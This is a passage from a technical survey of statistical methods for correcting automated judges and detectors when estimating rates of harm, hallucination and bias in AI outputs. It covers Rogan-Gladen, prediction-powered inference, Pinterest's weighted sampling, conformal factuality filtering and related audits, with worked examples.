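Every correction so far has relied on a flag rate that rises when the fault becomes more common. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automated quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them, including failures to place an order after the customer had confirmed it.

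The LLM judge behind the gate had often flagged such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate passed every one. Zhang and colleagues traced this to the gate's software, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule, and did not use the judge's scores. The scoring scheme also had no category for mistakes in the order itself, so the judge filed 113 of 114 notes about confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice".

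With an apparent rate of zero, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is zero or negative whatever the true rate is. If the gate's sensitivity is also zero, the formula becomes 0/0. Zhang and colleagues also consider a gate that flags 10% of conversations and catches about a fifth of the faulty ones, and calculate a true rate of 29% to 56%. They offer this only as an illustration. They did not measure the gate's specificity, and their figure of a fifth is the share of recurring kinds of defect that the gate caught, not the share of faulty conversations.

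A flag rate of zero can be informative if the developer has separate evidence that the detector works. If labelled examples had shown that the gate caught 90% of faulty conversations, no flags in 100 conversations would have put the true rate of faulty conversations below about 3.3%, by the rule of three.

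## Combining a few human labels with many automated verdicts

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses labelled examples only to learn a detector's error rates. If those examples are a random sample of the traffic itself, they also show directly how common harm is, and a developer can combine that information with the detector's verdicts on everything else. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a simple way to do this, usually called PPI:

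estimate = average verdict on the unlabelled items + average of (human label − verdict) on the labelled items.

Here a flag or a "harmful" label counts as 1, and anything else counts as 0. The second term estimates how far the detector's average is from the truth. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator". It requires no assumptions about how the detector makes mistakes, but the labelled items must be a random sample of the same traffic and must not have been used to tune the detector.

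Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and the example detector flags 2,880 of 100,000 requests. People label a separate random sample of 1,500 requests and find 14 harmful ones. The detector flags 42 of the 1,500, of which 13 are harmful and 29 harmless. The average difference between label and verdict is (14 − 42) / 1,500, or −1.87%, so the PPI estimate is 2.88% − 1.87% = 1.01%.

This is close to the truth, but the developer would have had a more precise estimate by ignoring the detector. With n labelled and N unlabelled items, the variance of the PPI estimate is

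Var(verdict) / N + Var(label − verdict) / n,

while the variance from human labels alone is Var(label) / n. When N is large, PPI therefore helps only if the difference between label and verdict varies less than the labels do. In the sample, people and the detector disagree about 30 requests, but only 14 requests are harmful. PPI's 95% margin of error is 0.72 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for the labels alone.

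### Weighting the detector by its usefulness

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the detector a weight, λ:

estimate = average human label + λ × (average verdict on unlabelled items − average verdict on labelled items).

With λ = 0 the estimate uses only human labels, and with λ = 1 it is plain PPI. The part in brackets averages zero over repeated random samples, so any fixed λ gives an unbiased estimate. With many unlabelled items, the estimate is most precise when λ equals the covariance of labels and verdicts divided by the variance of the verdicts.

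For yes-or-no verdicts, this weight, λ, is the share of flagged items that are harmful minus the share of unflagged items that are harmful. In the sample, these shares are 13/42 (31%) and 1/1,458 (0.07%), so λ is about 0.3. The detector flagged 2.80% of the labelled sample and 2.88% of the larger pool, which suggests that the sample had a slightly smaller share of harmful items than the pool. The tuned estimate therefore raises the human figure of 0.93% by 0.3 × 0.08 percentage points, to 0.96%.

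| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw flag rate | 2.88% | 0.10 |
| Human labels alone | 0.93% | 0.49 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.02% | 0.79 |
| Plain PPI | 1.01% | 0.72 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.96% | 0.41 |

As before, the raw flag rate's narrow interval misses the true 1%.

### How many labels the detector saves

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that when unlabelled items are plentiful, tuned PPI saves a share of the human labels roughly equal to the squared correlation between labels and verdicts. For a detector with sensitivity S and false-positive rate F, base rate π and apparent rate a, this is

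share saved ≈ π(1 − π)(S − F)² / [a(1 − a)].

The next table applies the formula to the example detector to show how many labels each version of PPI needs to match the precision of 1,000 human labels used alone.

| Base rate | Best λ | Labels needed, tuned PPI | Labels needed, plain PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 220 | 230 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 280 | 310 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 730 | 2,070 |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 960 | 19,700 |

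The detector reduces the number of human labels needed by more than three-quarters when half the items are harmful, but by only 4% when one in 1,000 is. Plain PPI does worse than human labels alone whenever the best λ is below 0.5, which happens for this detector when the base rate is below about 2.2%. That is also the base rate below which most of its flags are false.

As with precision, the false-positive rate matters most when harm is rare. At a base rate of 1%, cutting the example detector's false-positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would reduce the number of labels needed from 730 to about 260. Even a detector that caught only 45% of harmful items, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%, would need about 690 labels, slightly fewer than the original. A developer choosing a detector for this purpose should therefore compare squared correlations on a labelled random sample, rather than pick the detector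 that catches the most harm.

A developer can use the same calculation to plan how many human labels to collect, which is the subject of *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). To measure a 1% rate to within a quarter of a percentage point, a developer would need about 6,100 human labels without the example detector, or about 4,400 with it.

Gao and colleagues developed their method to compare machine-translation systems, but it can also be used to compare the safety of two models. If both models answer the same prompts, the developer can use the per-prompt differences in their human labels and in their automated verdicts. The number of human labels this saves depends on how well those differences correlate. A judge that agrees well with people overall may save few labels if it can't identify which of two similar models did worse on a given prompt.

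#### When there are very few labels

PPI++ intervals are guaranteed to improve on those from labels alone only as the number of labels grows large, because the developer has to estimate λ from the labels too, although the paper that introduced PPI++ describes them as always improving. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, tuned PPI beats using n human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.03 for 1,500.

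The usual interval calculation hides the problem, because it gives a narrower interval than labels alone even when the estimate is less accurate. In a test on protein data with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81, these intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Mani and colleagues recommend cross-fitting, in which the developer chooses λ on one half of the labels, calculates the estimate on the other half, swaps the halves and averages the results. This keeps the estimate unbiased but raises the required correlation for 20 labels to 0.35.

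The method fails in a more basic way when harm is rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,500 requests has a 22% chance of containing no harmful ones. The estimated λ is then zero, and the method estimates a rate of zero with a zero-width interval. The rule of three gives a more realistic result, an upper limit of 0.2%.

### Comparing the estimators

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods in theory, in simulations and on real votes. They assumed that the labelled items are a random sample of the items to be measured, and proved that with large samples plain PPI is always at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen, and tuned PPI is at least as precise as both. For yes-or-no verdicts, no other standard method can do better than tuned PPI without further assumptions.

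They also show that two other methods match it. One is maximum likelihood, which fits the base rate and both error rates to all the data together. The other, which a developer can do in a spreadsheet, replaces each verdict with the share of harmful items among the human-labelled items that got that verdict. In the example, each flagged request counts as 13/42 of a harmful one and each unflagged request as 1/1,458, which again gives 0.96%.

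The simulations used 2,000 items, of which people labelled between 1% and 10%. The judges had sensitivities and specificities of 60% to 80%. Intervals from tuned PPI were typically 35–55% narrower than those from plain PPI. Rogan-Gladen did worst with weak judges. When both sensitivity and specificity were 60%, its intervals were about ten times as wide as those of tuned PPI.

The real data were Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 to three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. Chen and colleagues treated a random 10% of the votes as human labels and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They repeated the test on 1,000 random splits, aiming for intervals that contain the true win rate 90% of the time.

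| Method | Average interval width (percentage points) | How often the interval contained the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | Not comparable | From 0% to nearly 100% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76–96 | 100% |
| Plain PPI | 35–44 | Slightly over 90% |
| Tuned PPI | 27–30 | About 90% |

Tuned PPI clearly beats the other corrections here, but the comparison doesn't include an estimate from human labels alone. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 votes would give a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide, so these judges added little or nothing. The savings formula likewise implies that the best judge saved about 20% of the labels and the worst about 2%. The simulated base rates ranged only from 10% to 90%, so they don't cover the rare harm that safety teams usually measure.

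Tuned PPI is not always the best choice for ratings with several grades, because it assumes that each extra point from the judge means the same increase in human-rated quality. In simulations where the top grade marked a much bigger increase than the others, all the corrected intervals remained reliable, but estimating the average human score separately for each judge grade gave narrower intervals than tuned PPI.

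### Labels from this traffic or error rates from elsewhere

PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen and doesn't require stable error rates, but it needs fresh labels drawn at random from the data being measured. Rogan-Gladen can reuse labels from another month or another model, as long as the error rates carry over to the new data.

Without random sampling, plain PPI can give an impossible estimate. If reviewers in the example had labelled only the 42 flagged requests, the average difference between label and verdict would have been −69%, and plain PPI would have estimated the rate of harm at −66%.

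A developer cannot get the advantages of both PPI++ and Rogan-Gladen at once. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that if a developer uses PPI++ with labels from a different model, the only λ that removes the bias is 1/(S − F), which turns the estimate into Rogan-Gladen. As the judge approaches guessing, the usual λ shrinks towards zero, so the estimate relies increasingly on the human labels, while 1/(S − F) grows without limit.

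In that paper's biology comparison, using shared error rates had put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen. PPI++ with labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points (interval 5.9 to 23.7) when the true lead was 4.8. Doubling the number of labels gave 14.2 points (interval 9.0 to 19.5). Both intervals exclude the true lead. PPI is unbiased only on average over random samples, so an unrepresentative set of labelled questions may explain the error. On mathematics, where the models were practically tied, PPI++ correctly found no clear difference.

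### Pinterest's daily measurements

A random sample can give some items a higher chance of selection than others. Every day for over a year, Pinterest has used the risk-weighted sampling described earlier, with a language model doing most of the labelling.

Dobi and colleagues measure the share of views, not of items, that go to content breaking a given rule. One violating image seen 10,000 times therefore counts as much as 10,000 violating images seen once each. Each item's sampling weight is

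w = Cᵛ × (sᵞ + ε),

where C is its number of views, s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models and ε is the small constant that keeps every item in play. The exponents control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and Pinterest normally sets both to 1. Items without a score get a typical one, so new content isn't left out.

If p is an item's chance of selection in one draw and Y is 1 for a violation, the estimate is

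Σ(C × Y / p) / Σ(C / p).

With both exponents at 1 and ε negligible, the views cancel out and each sampled item counts in proportion to 1/s. Suppose the sample contains 100 items with a score of 0.5, of which 30 are violations, and 100 items with a score of 0.005, none of which are. The unweighted share of violations is 15%. The weighted share is (30 × 2) / (100 × 2 + 100 × 200), or 0.3%. One violation among the low-scoring items would have raised the weighted share to 1.3%, which is why Pinterest's system checks for days when a few heavily weighted items dominate the result.

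A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as with the second classifier in the earlier search for misses. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the score much worse at separating violations from other content. The interval became 63% wider, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value.

#### Checking the language model's labels

Reweighting can't correct mistakes in the labels. At Pinterest, policy experts review the model's prompt, and the model has to perform well enough on expert-labelled examples before a new measurement starts. Pinterest also compares its results with majority votes of three human reviewers. Once measurement has started, people check a random subsample of the daily items, and the team retests the model on updated expert examples. These checks are needed whenever the model changes, because recall varies between models. On one policy,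 it ranged from 14 percentage points below that of a single human reviewer to 4 points above.

False positives are the main danger. In the earlier case, where the base rate and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%, about half of the reported violations are false. False positives also hide progress, since a 20% fall in the true rate would look like a fall of about 9%. According to Dobi and colleagues, most of these false positives are content that comes close to breaking the rule, but they still count them as errors.

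Pinterest publishes the uncorrected figure by default. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction only when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the system should detect. That smallest change is 5% to 6.5% from one week to another for three typical policies with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day.

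The rule keeps the published figure simple, but it is hard to apply to very rare violations. At a measured rate of 0.1%, the team would have to confirm that the false-positive rate is below 0.01%, which by the rule of three takes about 30,000 clean items without a false alarm. Pinterest has a partial safeguard. When a sudden increase sets off an alert, the system relabels the same items and experts check the most influential ones before anyone accepts the increase as real. If the model caused the increase, the team remeasures the model's error rates and corrects the figures for the affected days.

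The human-checked items come from the same weighted sampling scheme, so their error rates apply to the weighted data. These items could also be used for a prediction-powered inference (PPI) correction, based on the weighted average difference between human and model labels.

### Estimating the grader's bias and the result together

PPI corrects an average without explaining why the judge and the people differ. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose a regression that estimates the graders' biases and the quality of the models at the same time. In its simplest form, for scores from 1 to 10, each grade depends on

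φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model.

The grader variable is +1 for an automated grader and −1 for a human, and the model variable is +1 for model A and −1 for model B. The regression treats φ as a position on a continuous scale and estimates the cut-points that divide this scale into ten grades. It is a Bayesian regression that starts from weak assumptions about each coefficient and produces a range of plausible values instead of a single estimate.

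In a simulated example, a person and an automated grader both score 100 answers, 50 from model A and 50 from model B. In the regression, β₁ is negative, which means the automated grader is stricter, and β₂ is positive, which means model A is better. If the automated grader had scored only model A and the person only model B, model B could have looked better.

The regression can include terms for other biases. A separate coefficient for each pair of grader and model shows whether a grader favours answers from its own model family, and a term for length shows whether it prefers longer answers. When there are many graders, the regression can group them as human or automated, so that the estimate for a grader with few scores also draws on scores from others in its group.

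The regression can also explain why graders disagree. In another simulated example, agreement between graders was worse than chance. When the researchers removed each grader's average strictness, agreement rose substantially, so the graders had mostly agreed about which answers were better. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a later paper on the same framework, extends it to correct biases as well as measure them. Both papers demonstrate the method on simulated data, which shows that it can find the kinds of bias it assumes but not that real graders have them.

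That assumption can fail for a harm detector. Suppose a developer has human labels for one model, whose true rate of harm is 1%, and the example detector flags 2.88% of its responses. A simple version of the regression would treat the excess as a constant shift in log-odds, here about 1.08. If a second model had a true rate of 10%, the detector would flag 10.8% of its responses, and subtracting the same shift would give an estimate of 4%. Rogan-Gladen would give the correct 10%, since the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same for both models. Adding a coefficient for each grader-model pair would remove the error, but estimating that coefficient reliably requires human labels for the second model too.

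## Calibrating hallucination detectors

Every correction so far needs human labels, and hallucinations are particularly awkward to label because the labeller has to check the text against something outside it. That can be a given source, such as a retrieved document, or the facts of the world. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two standards as rules for an answer and a reference text:

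- **Faithfulness:** an answer is hallucinated if the reference fails to support at least one of its claims.
- **Factual correctness:** an answer is hallucinated if the reference contradicts at least one of its claims, or if at least one specific claim, such as a name or date, is false.

Suppose the question is who wrote *Hamlet*, and the reference says only "William Shakespeare".

| Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
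|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | Clean | Clean |
| Shakespeare, around 1600 | Hallucinated | Clean |
| Shakespeare, in 1750 | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Christopher Marlowe | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

The standards also lead to different verdicts when the source is wrong. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a document dates Google's founding to 2001 and a model answers 1998, which is true but unfaithful to the document. Even the factual rule above would count this answer as hallucinated, because that rule treats the reference as correct.

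Faithfulness to the source is the natural standard for a tool that summarises contracts, while factual correctness suits one that answers general questions. Some labelled datasets allow for both. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) explains that annotators for the summarisation benchmark FaithBench used a separate label, "benign", for statements that were true but absent from the article.

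Valjakka and colleagues measured how much the choice between faithfulness and factual correctness matters. A person labelled 900 answers from three small language models for factual correctness and found 401 hallucinated and 499 clean. Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers twice, once with a prompt describing each criterion. The table pools the published error counts for four of the judges.

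| Judge | Sensitivity, faithfulness prompt | FPR, faithfulness prompt | Sensitivity, factual prompt | FPR, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 76% | 88% | 15% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 51% | 84% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 17% | 86% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73% | 43% | 35% | 5% |

GPT-5.4 would have estimated the hallucination rate at 86% with the faithfulness prompt and 48% with the factual prompt, compared with the human figure of 45%. Most of its false positives under the faithfulness prompt were probably correct verdicts on a different question. In a separate test, removing the extra detail from answers cut the false-positive rate under that prompt from 52.9% to 23.2%. However, all four judges missed more hallucinations with the factual prompt, and Llama-3-8B missed almost two-thirds.

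### How the detectors work

**Claim checkers** split an answer into short claims, look for evidence on each one in the supplied documents or through a web search, and use a model to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. This model can be an LLM judge or a much smaller entailment model, which is trained to decide whether one text follows from another. If the splitter drops a claim, it never gets checked. *GANDR* (2026) reports a precision of 0.802 and a recall of 0.875 for a legal claim checker, on a sample of 148 claims that two law-trained annotators labelled. The annotators saw only the claims the splitter produced, so the true recall could be lower.

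**Agreement methods** need no source. The developer asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ, on the theory that a model that is making something up will make up something different each time. Semantic entropy, the best-known version, groups the answers by meaning and calculates

SE = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one, the semantic entropy is about 0.90. If all ten mean the same thing, it is zero.

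Semantic entropy gives the lowest possible score to a model that repeats the same mistake ten times. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on seven datasets of 30 to 200 questions each. The share of hallucinated cases in which every answer had the same meaning ranged from 39% to 99% across the datasets. A threshold low enough to catch those cases would flag everything, and any higher threshold could catch at most 61% of hallucinated cases on the most favourable dataset and 1% on the least favourable. With GPT-5.4, the AUROC of standard semantic entropy was between 0.48 and 0.62.

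Disagreement between answers doesn't always indicate a hallucination. For example, 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable answers to the question of how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. Pawar and colleagues found that adding token probabilities often helped, but no method was best in every case. Detector performance also depends on the sampling settings, including temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 lowered the average AUROC of the study's combined classifiers from 0.700 to 0.461 on one dataset and raised it from 0.634 to 0.706 on another. A threshold set at one temperature therefore shouldn't be reused at another.

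**Probes** read the model's activations. As the model writes, the probes built by Obeso and colleagues estimate the probability that each token is hallucinated. The score for a name, date or citation is the highest probability among its tokens. On long answers, at a false-positive rate of 10%, the best probes caught 68% of hallucinated items for one Llama model and 72% for another, while semantic entropy caught 27% and 39%. The probes were not designed to catch false relationships between real things, such as a discovery credited to the wrong scientist.

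**LLM judges** read the question and answer, sometimes with a reference, and give a verdict. The verdict depends heavily on how the prompt defines a hallucination, as the table of judges showed.

### Audits against known labels

Several recent audits report sensitivity and false-positive rates or give enough data to calculate them. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares GPT-5-mini with the human labels of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) checks a judge's verdicts on records of AI agents at work. *HalluPeer* (2026) covers real scientific peer reviews. Obeso and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 with web search, which had labelled their probes' training data, on 100 Wikipedia passages in which they had planted errors.

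| Detector | Labelled items | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini on TruthfulQA | 1,853 answers | 99.5% | 8.5% |
| LLM judge on agent records | About 224 records | 92% | About 51% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on peer reviews | 20 hallucinations, plus clean items | 100% | 22.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 on peer reviews | The same | 85% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with search | 904 planted errors, plus unchanged items | 80.6% | 15.8% |

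The GPT-5-mini result probably overstates the judge's accuracy, because the researchers dropped 147 of the 2,000 answers that the judge first called hallucinated and then, on a second look, called factual. If people had marked all 147 as correct, the judge's false-positive rate on its first pass would have been about 20%.

For the agent records, *Beyond Final Answers* reports a precision of 79.7%, with 36 false alarms and 12 misses, but no false-positive rate. If the published Cohen's kappa of 0.456 refers to the same yes-or-no verdicts, only about 71 of the records were clean, and the judge flagged about half of them. In that case, its precision was still fairly high because about two-thirds of the records contained a hallucination.

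Twenty hallucinations are too few to rank the two peer-review detectors by sensitivity. Catching all 20 is consistent with a true sensitivity of 86%, and catching 17 is consistent with anything from 62% to 97%. The difference in false alarms is much clearer, and it matters more for screening large numbers of mostly clean reviews.

Errors by Obeso and colleagues' labeller limit what can be learned about the probes it helped to test. Suppose a fifth of the items in ordinary answers were hallucinated, and the labeller made mistakes at the same rates as on the planted errors. Only 56% of the items it labelled as hallucinated would actually be hallucinated, so a perfect probe would appear to have a sensitivity of 56%. The actual probes scored about 70%, so either the labeller is more accurate on ordinary answers than on the planted errors, or more than a fifth of the items are hallucinated, or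 the probes have learned some of the labeller's mistakes.

#### Two checkers, two hallucination rates

Without human labels, the reported hallucination rate depends mostly on the checker. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two checkers on 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. MiniCheck, an entailment model, flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported, an LLM judge flagged 11.0%, and both flagged only 8.7%.

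*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that the measured share of unsupported citations in the same outputs rose from about 3% to between 14% and 18% as the checker got stricter. On human-labelled examples, the strict checkers wrongly flagged 75% of the supported citations. That false-positive rate can't hold for the ordinary outputs, where the strict checker flagged fewer than one citation in five. The labelled examples must have been much harder, so the 75% can't be used in a Rogan-Gladen correction for the ordinary outputs.

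Many audits check only what the detector flagged, which leaves its sensitivity unknown. In *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, the detector Lynx had a precision of 0.36 to 0.57, partly because it flagged refusals and incomplete answers. GPT-5 reviewed every flag and kept only the real hallucinations. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a better design, in which experts also read 100 of the claims the checker had accepted.

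Human labels also contain errors. In *NewsBench* (2026), fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims about the news that a judge had called false and experts had called true, and found the judge's verdict right or defensible in 60% of them. They reviewed only disagreements, so the finding doesn't give a corrected error rate.

### Crude labels make detectors look better

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers have labelled answers by how many words each shares with a reference answer. The usual measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of each text, then combines the two results into an F1 score. A common rule is to label answers that score below 0.3 as hallucinated.

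Suppose the reference is "Paris". The answer "Paris" has an F1 score of 1. "The capital of France is Paris" shares one of its six words with the reference, so its precision is 1/6 and its recall is 1. That gives an F1 of 0.29, so the rule labels the answer a hallucination.

Long answers get labelled as hallucinated more often, whether or not they are true. A detector whose scores also rise with length will match those labels and appear to work. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved that a bias shared by the detector and the labels distorts AUROC rankings of detectors. They tested seven ways of labelling answers and found that LLM judges were the least affected by length.

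*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much ROUGE labels can inflate a hallucination detector's AUROC. For answers from the model Mistral to real Google queries, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with labels from an LLM judge. Semantic entropy fell from 0.836 to 0.729. The paper reports the first drop as 45.9%, but that is relative to the lower figure. Relative to the original, it is about 31%. ROUGE labels didn't inflate every result, since for Llama's answers to trivia questions, perplexity scored 0.733 with ROUGE labels and 0.789 with the judge's.

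The judge was an imperfect standard. Three people labelled 200 of the answers, a sample chosen to include many on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. By the human labels, 40% of the answers that ROUGE flagged as hallucinated were hallucinated, compared with 74% of those the judge flagged. Because of how the sample was chosen, neither figure applies to ordinary answers.

ROUGE missed about half of the hallucinations even when its thresholds were tuned, on separate answers, to match Valjakka and colleagues' human labels. The thresholds that best matched those labels were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.3 or 0.5 in earlier studies.

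### One claim or a whole answer

Some detectors give a verdict on each claim, but users usually see a whole answer. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of clean claims and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one claim in about 45% (1 − 0.98³⁰) of clean answers that contain 30 claims.

| Claims in a clean answer | Answers flagged, claim-level FPR 2% | Answers flagged, claim-level FPR 0.2% |
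|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 10% | 1% |
| 30 | 45% | 6% |
| 100 | 87% | 18% |

Errors are seldom independent, since a detector that misclassifies one sentence about a topic may misclassify the next one too. The answer-level rate could be as low as 2% if false alarms cluster in a few answers, and would be 60% if no answer had more than one. A developer can't tell from the claim-level rate alone which figure is closer.

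The remedy is the same as for agents' tasks. The developer collects answers with no hallucinated claims, records the score of the most suspicious claim in each, and sets the threshold using those scores. False alarms don't need to be independent across claims, because the collected answers already reflect any clustering.

The answer-level false-alarm rate is then an average over short and long answers. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) describes a dataset whose answers range from fewer than six claims to dozens. Long answers in such a dataset would account for most of the false alarms, so it makes sense to report the rate by length, or to set separate thresholds if there are enough clean answers of each length.

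Getting enough human-checked answers to calibrate a hallucination detector is expensive. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports a cost of about $7.50 for each claim that people checked from scratch. Showing that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of clean answers takes about 300 clean answers with no false alarms. If each answer contains 30 claims, people must check 9,000 claims, at a cost of about $67,500, not counting the answers that turn out to contain a hallucination.

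Sensitivity changes in the opposite direction. If a detector has a 50% chance of catching each false claim, independently of the others, it flags at least 87.5% of answers that contain three false claims. It may flag some of those answers because of a true claim, so high answer-level sensitivity doesn't mean the detector can show a reader what is wrong.

At their 10% false-positive rate per item, the probes of Obeso and colleagues would have an 88% chance of raising at least one false alarm on an answer with 20 correct names and dates, if errors were independent. In a separate experiment, the researchers made the model give up on a question as soon as any token's score crossed a threshold. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical.

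### Removing doubtful claims with a guarantee

A long answer usually contains something doubtful, so a developer may prefer to delete the doubtful claims and keep the rest. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to do this so that every remaining claim is true in a chosen fraction of answers. A high score in this method means confidence that a claim is true, whereas in most detectors a high score signals a likely hallucination.

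1. Split each calibration answer into claims, score them, and have people label each claim true or false.
2. For each answer i, find rᵢ, the lowest cut-off that would remove every false claim. This lies just above the score of its highest-scoring false claim.
3. With n answers and an allowed failure rate α, sort the values of rᵢ from lowest to highest and use the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
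4. In new answers, delete every claim that scores below this cut-off and join the remaining ones into a text.

Suppose an answer has true claims scoring 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 and false claims scoring 0.70 and 0.30. Its rᵢ, the lowest cut-off that removes both false claims, is just above 0.70, so the true claim at 0.60 is removed too. With 50 such answers and α set to 20%, the overall cut-off is the 41st-lowest rᵢ, so up to nine of the 50 could still contain a false claim.

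The guarantee follows from the same ranking argument as conformal p-values. If the new answer is exchangeable with the calibration answers, the probability that all its remaining claims are true is at least 1 − α. The guarantee covers the answer as a whole, so it holds however many claims the answer contains.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, labelling 50 answers from each of three datasets themselves. They scored each claim by how often it reappeared in five other answers to the same prompt. For short biographies, removing roughly half of all claims raised the share of answers with no false claim from about 25% to about 80%. A gain of about 15 percentage points required removing a quarter of the claims on search questions, and a similar gain on mathematics problems required removing about a tenth. They also repeatedly split the data in half, using one half to set the cut-off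 and the other to test it. Across these splits, the share of fully factual answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, so a developer with only 25 calibration answers could end up well below the target.

#### Where the guarantee falls short

An answer with every claim deleted counts as correct. Suppose the target is 90% correct answers and the filter empties 60% of answers. The guarantee allows 10% of all answers to contain a false claim, and these must come from the 40% that still contain claims. Up to a quarter of the answers users can read could therefore contain a false claim.

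Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, recommend reporting what share of answers are non-empty and what share of those are fully factual. In tests on biographies, search questions and mathematics, strict factuality targets left many answers empty or with too little content to be useful. Larger language models weren't reliably better at scoring claims, and a small entailment model did as well or better with less than a hundredth of the computation.

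They also tested the filter on answers unlike those in the calibration set. With a cut-off calibrated on GPT-4's claims, answers from a small Qwen model could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones also pushed the results well below it. Adding enough false claims of the same kind to the calibration set restored the guarantee, but the filter then left far more answers empty, because the scores couldn't separate the planted claims from true ones and it had to delete both.

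Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) point out in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* that this guarantee, like a limit on false alarms, holds only on average and can fail for particular topics. They developed a version whose guarantee can take the topic into account, and a way to train the scoring function so that the method deletes fewer true claims. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method that adjusts the cut-off to the prompt.

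Deleting claims one by one causes another problem in mathematics, where a step may make no sense without the one before it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by recording which claims depend on which and requiring that the remaining claims still make sense together. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the true dependencies are often unknown in practice.

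*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (October 2026) applied the filter to agents that decide for themselves what to search for. Under stricter targets, fewer answers kept any claims, but a larger share of those that did were fully supported. So the worst case in the arithmetic above, where errors are concentrated in the few answers that still contain claims, did not occur in those experiments.

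## Bias detectors and errors that differ between groups

Bias is usually a difference in how a model treats groups, whereas a hallucination is a fault in a single answer. For example, a model may write more hostile text about one group than another, or help one party's supporters more readily than the other's. To measure that difference, a detector has to estimate the rate of hostile or helpful answers correctly for each group, or be wrong by the same amount for each.

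To compare toxicity or negative sentiment across groups, developers run a classifier on texts about each group and compare the average scores or the shares above a threshold. Stereotypes depend more on meaning than on particular words, so developers often use LLM judges to find them. The judge in *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) gives each response a bias score, with a threshold at 3.0. When the researchers ran it twice on 200 responses, 6% of the stereotype labels changed, mostly for long responses that scored near the threshold. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a judge of social bias agreed with the majority of human annotators 79% of the time. Agreement rose to 97% after annotators reviewed the disagreements, but they had read the judge's reasons by then, so the 97% isn't an independent check.

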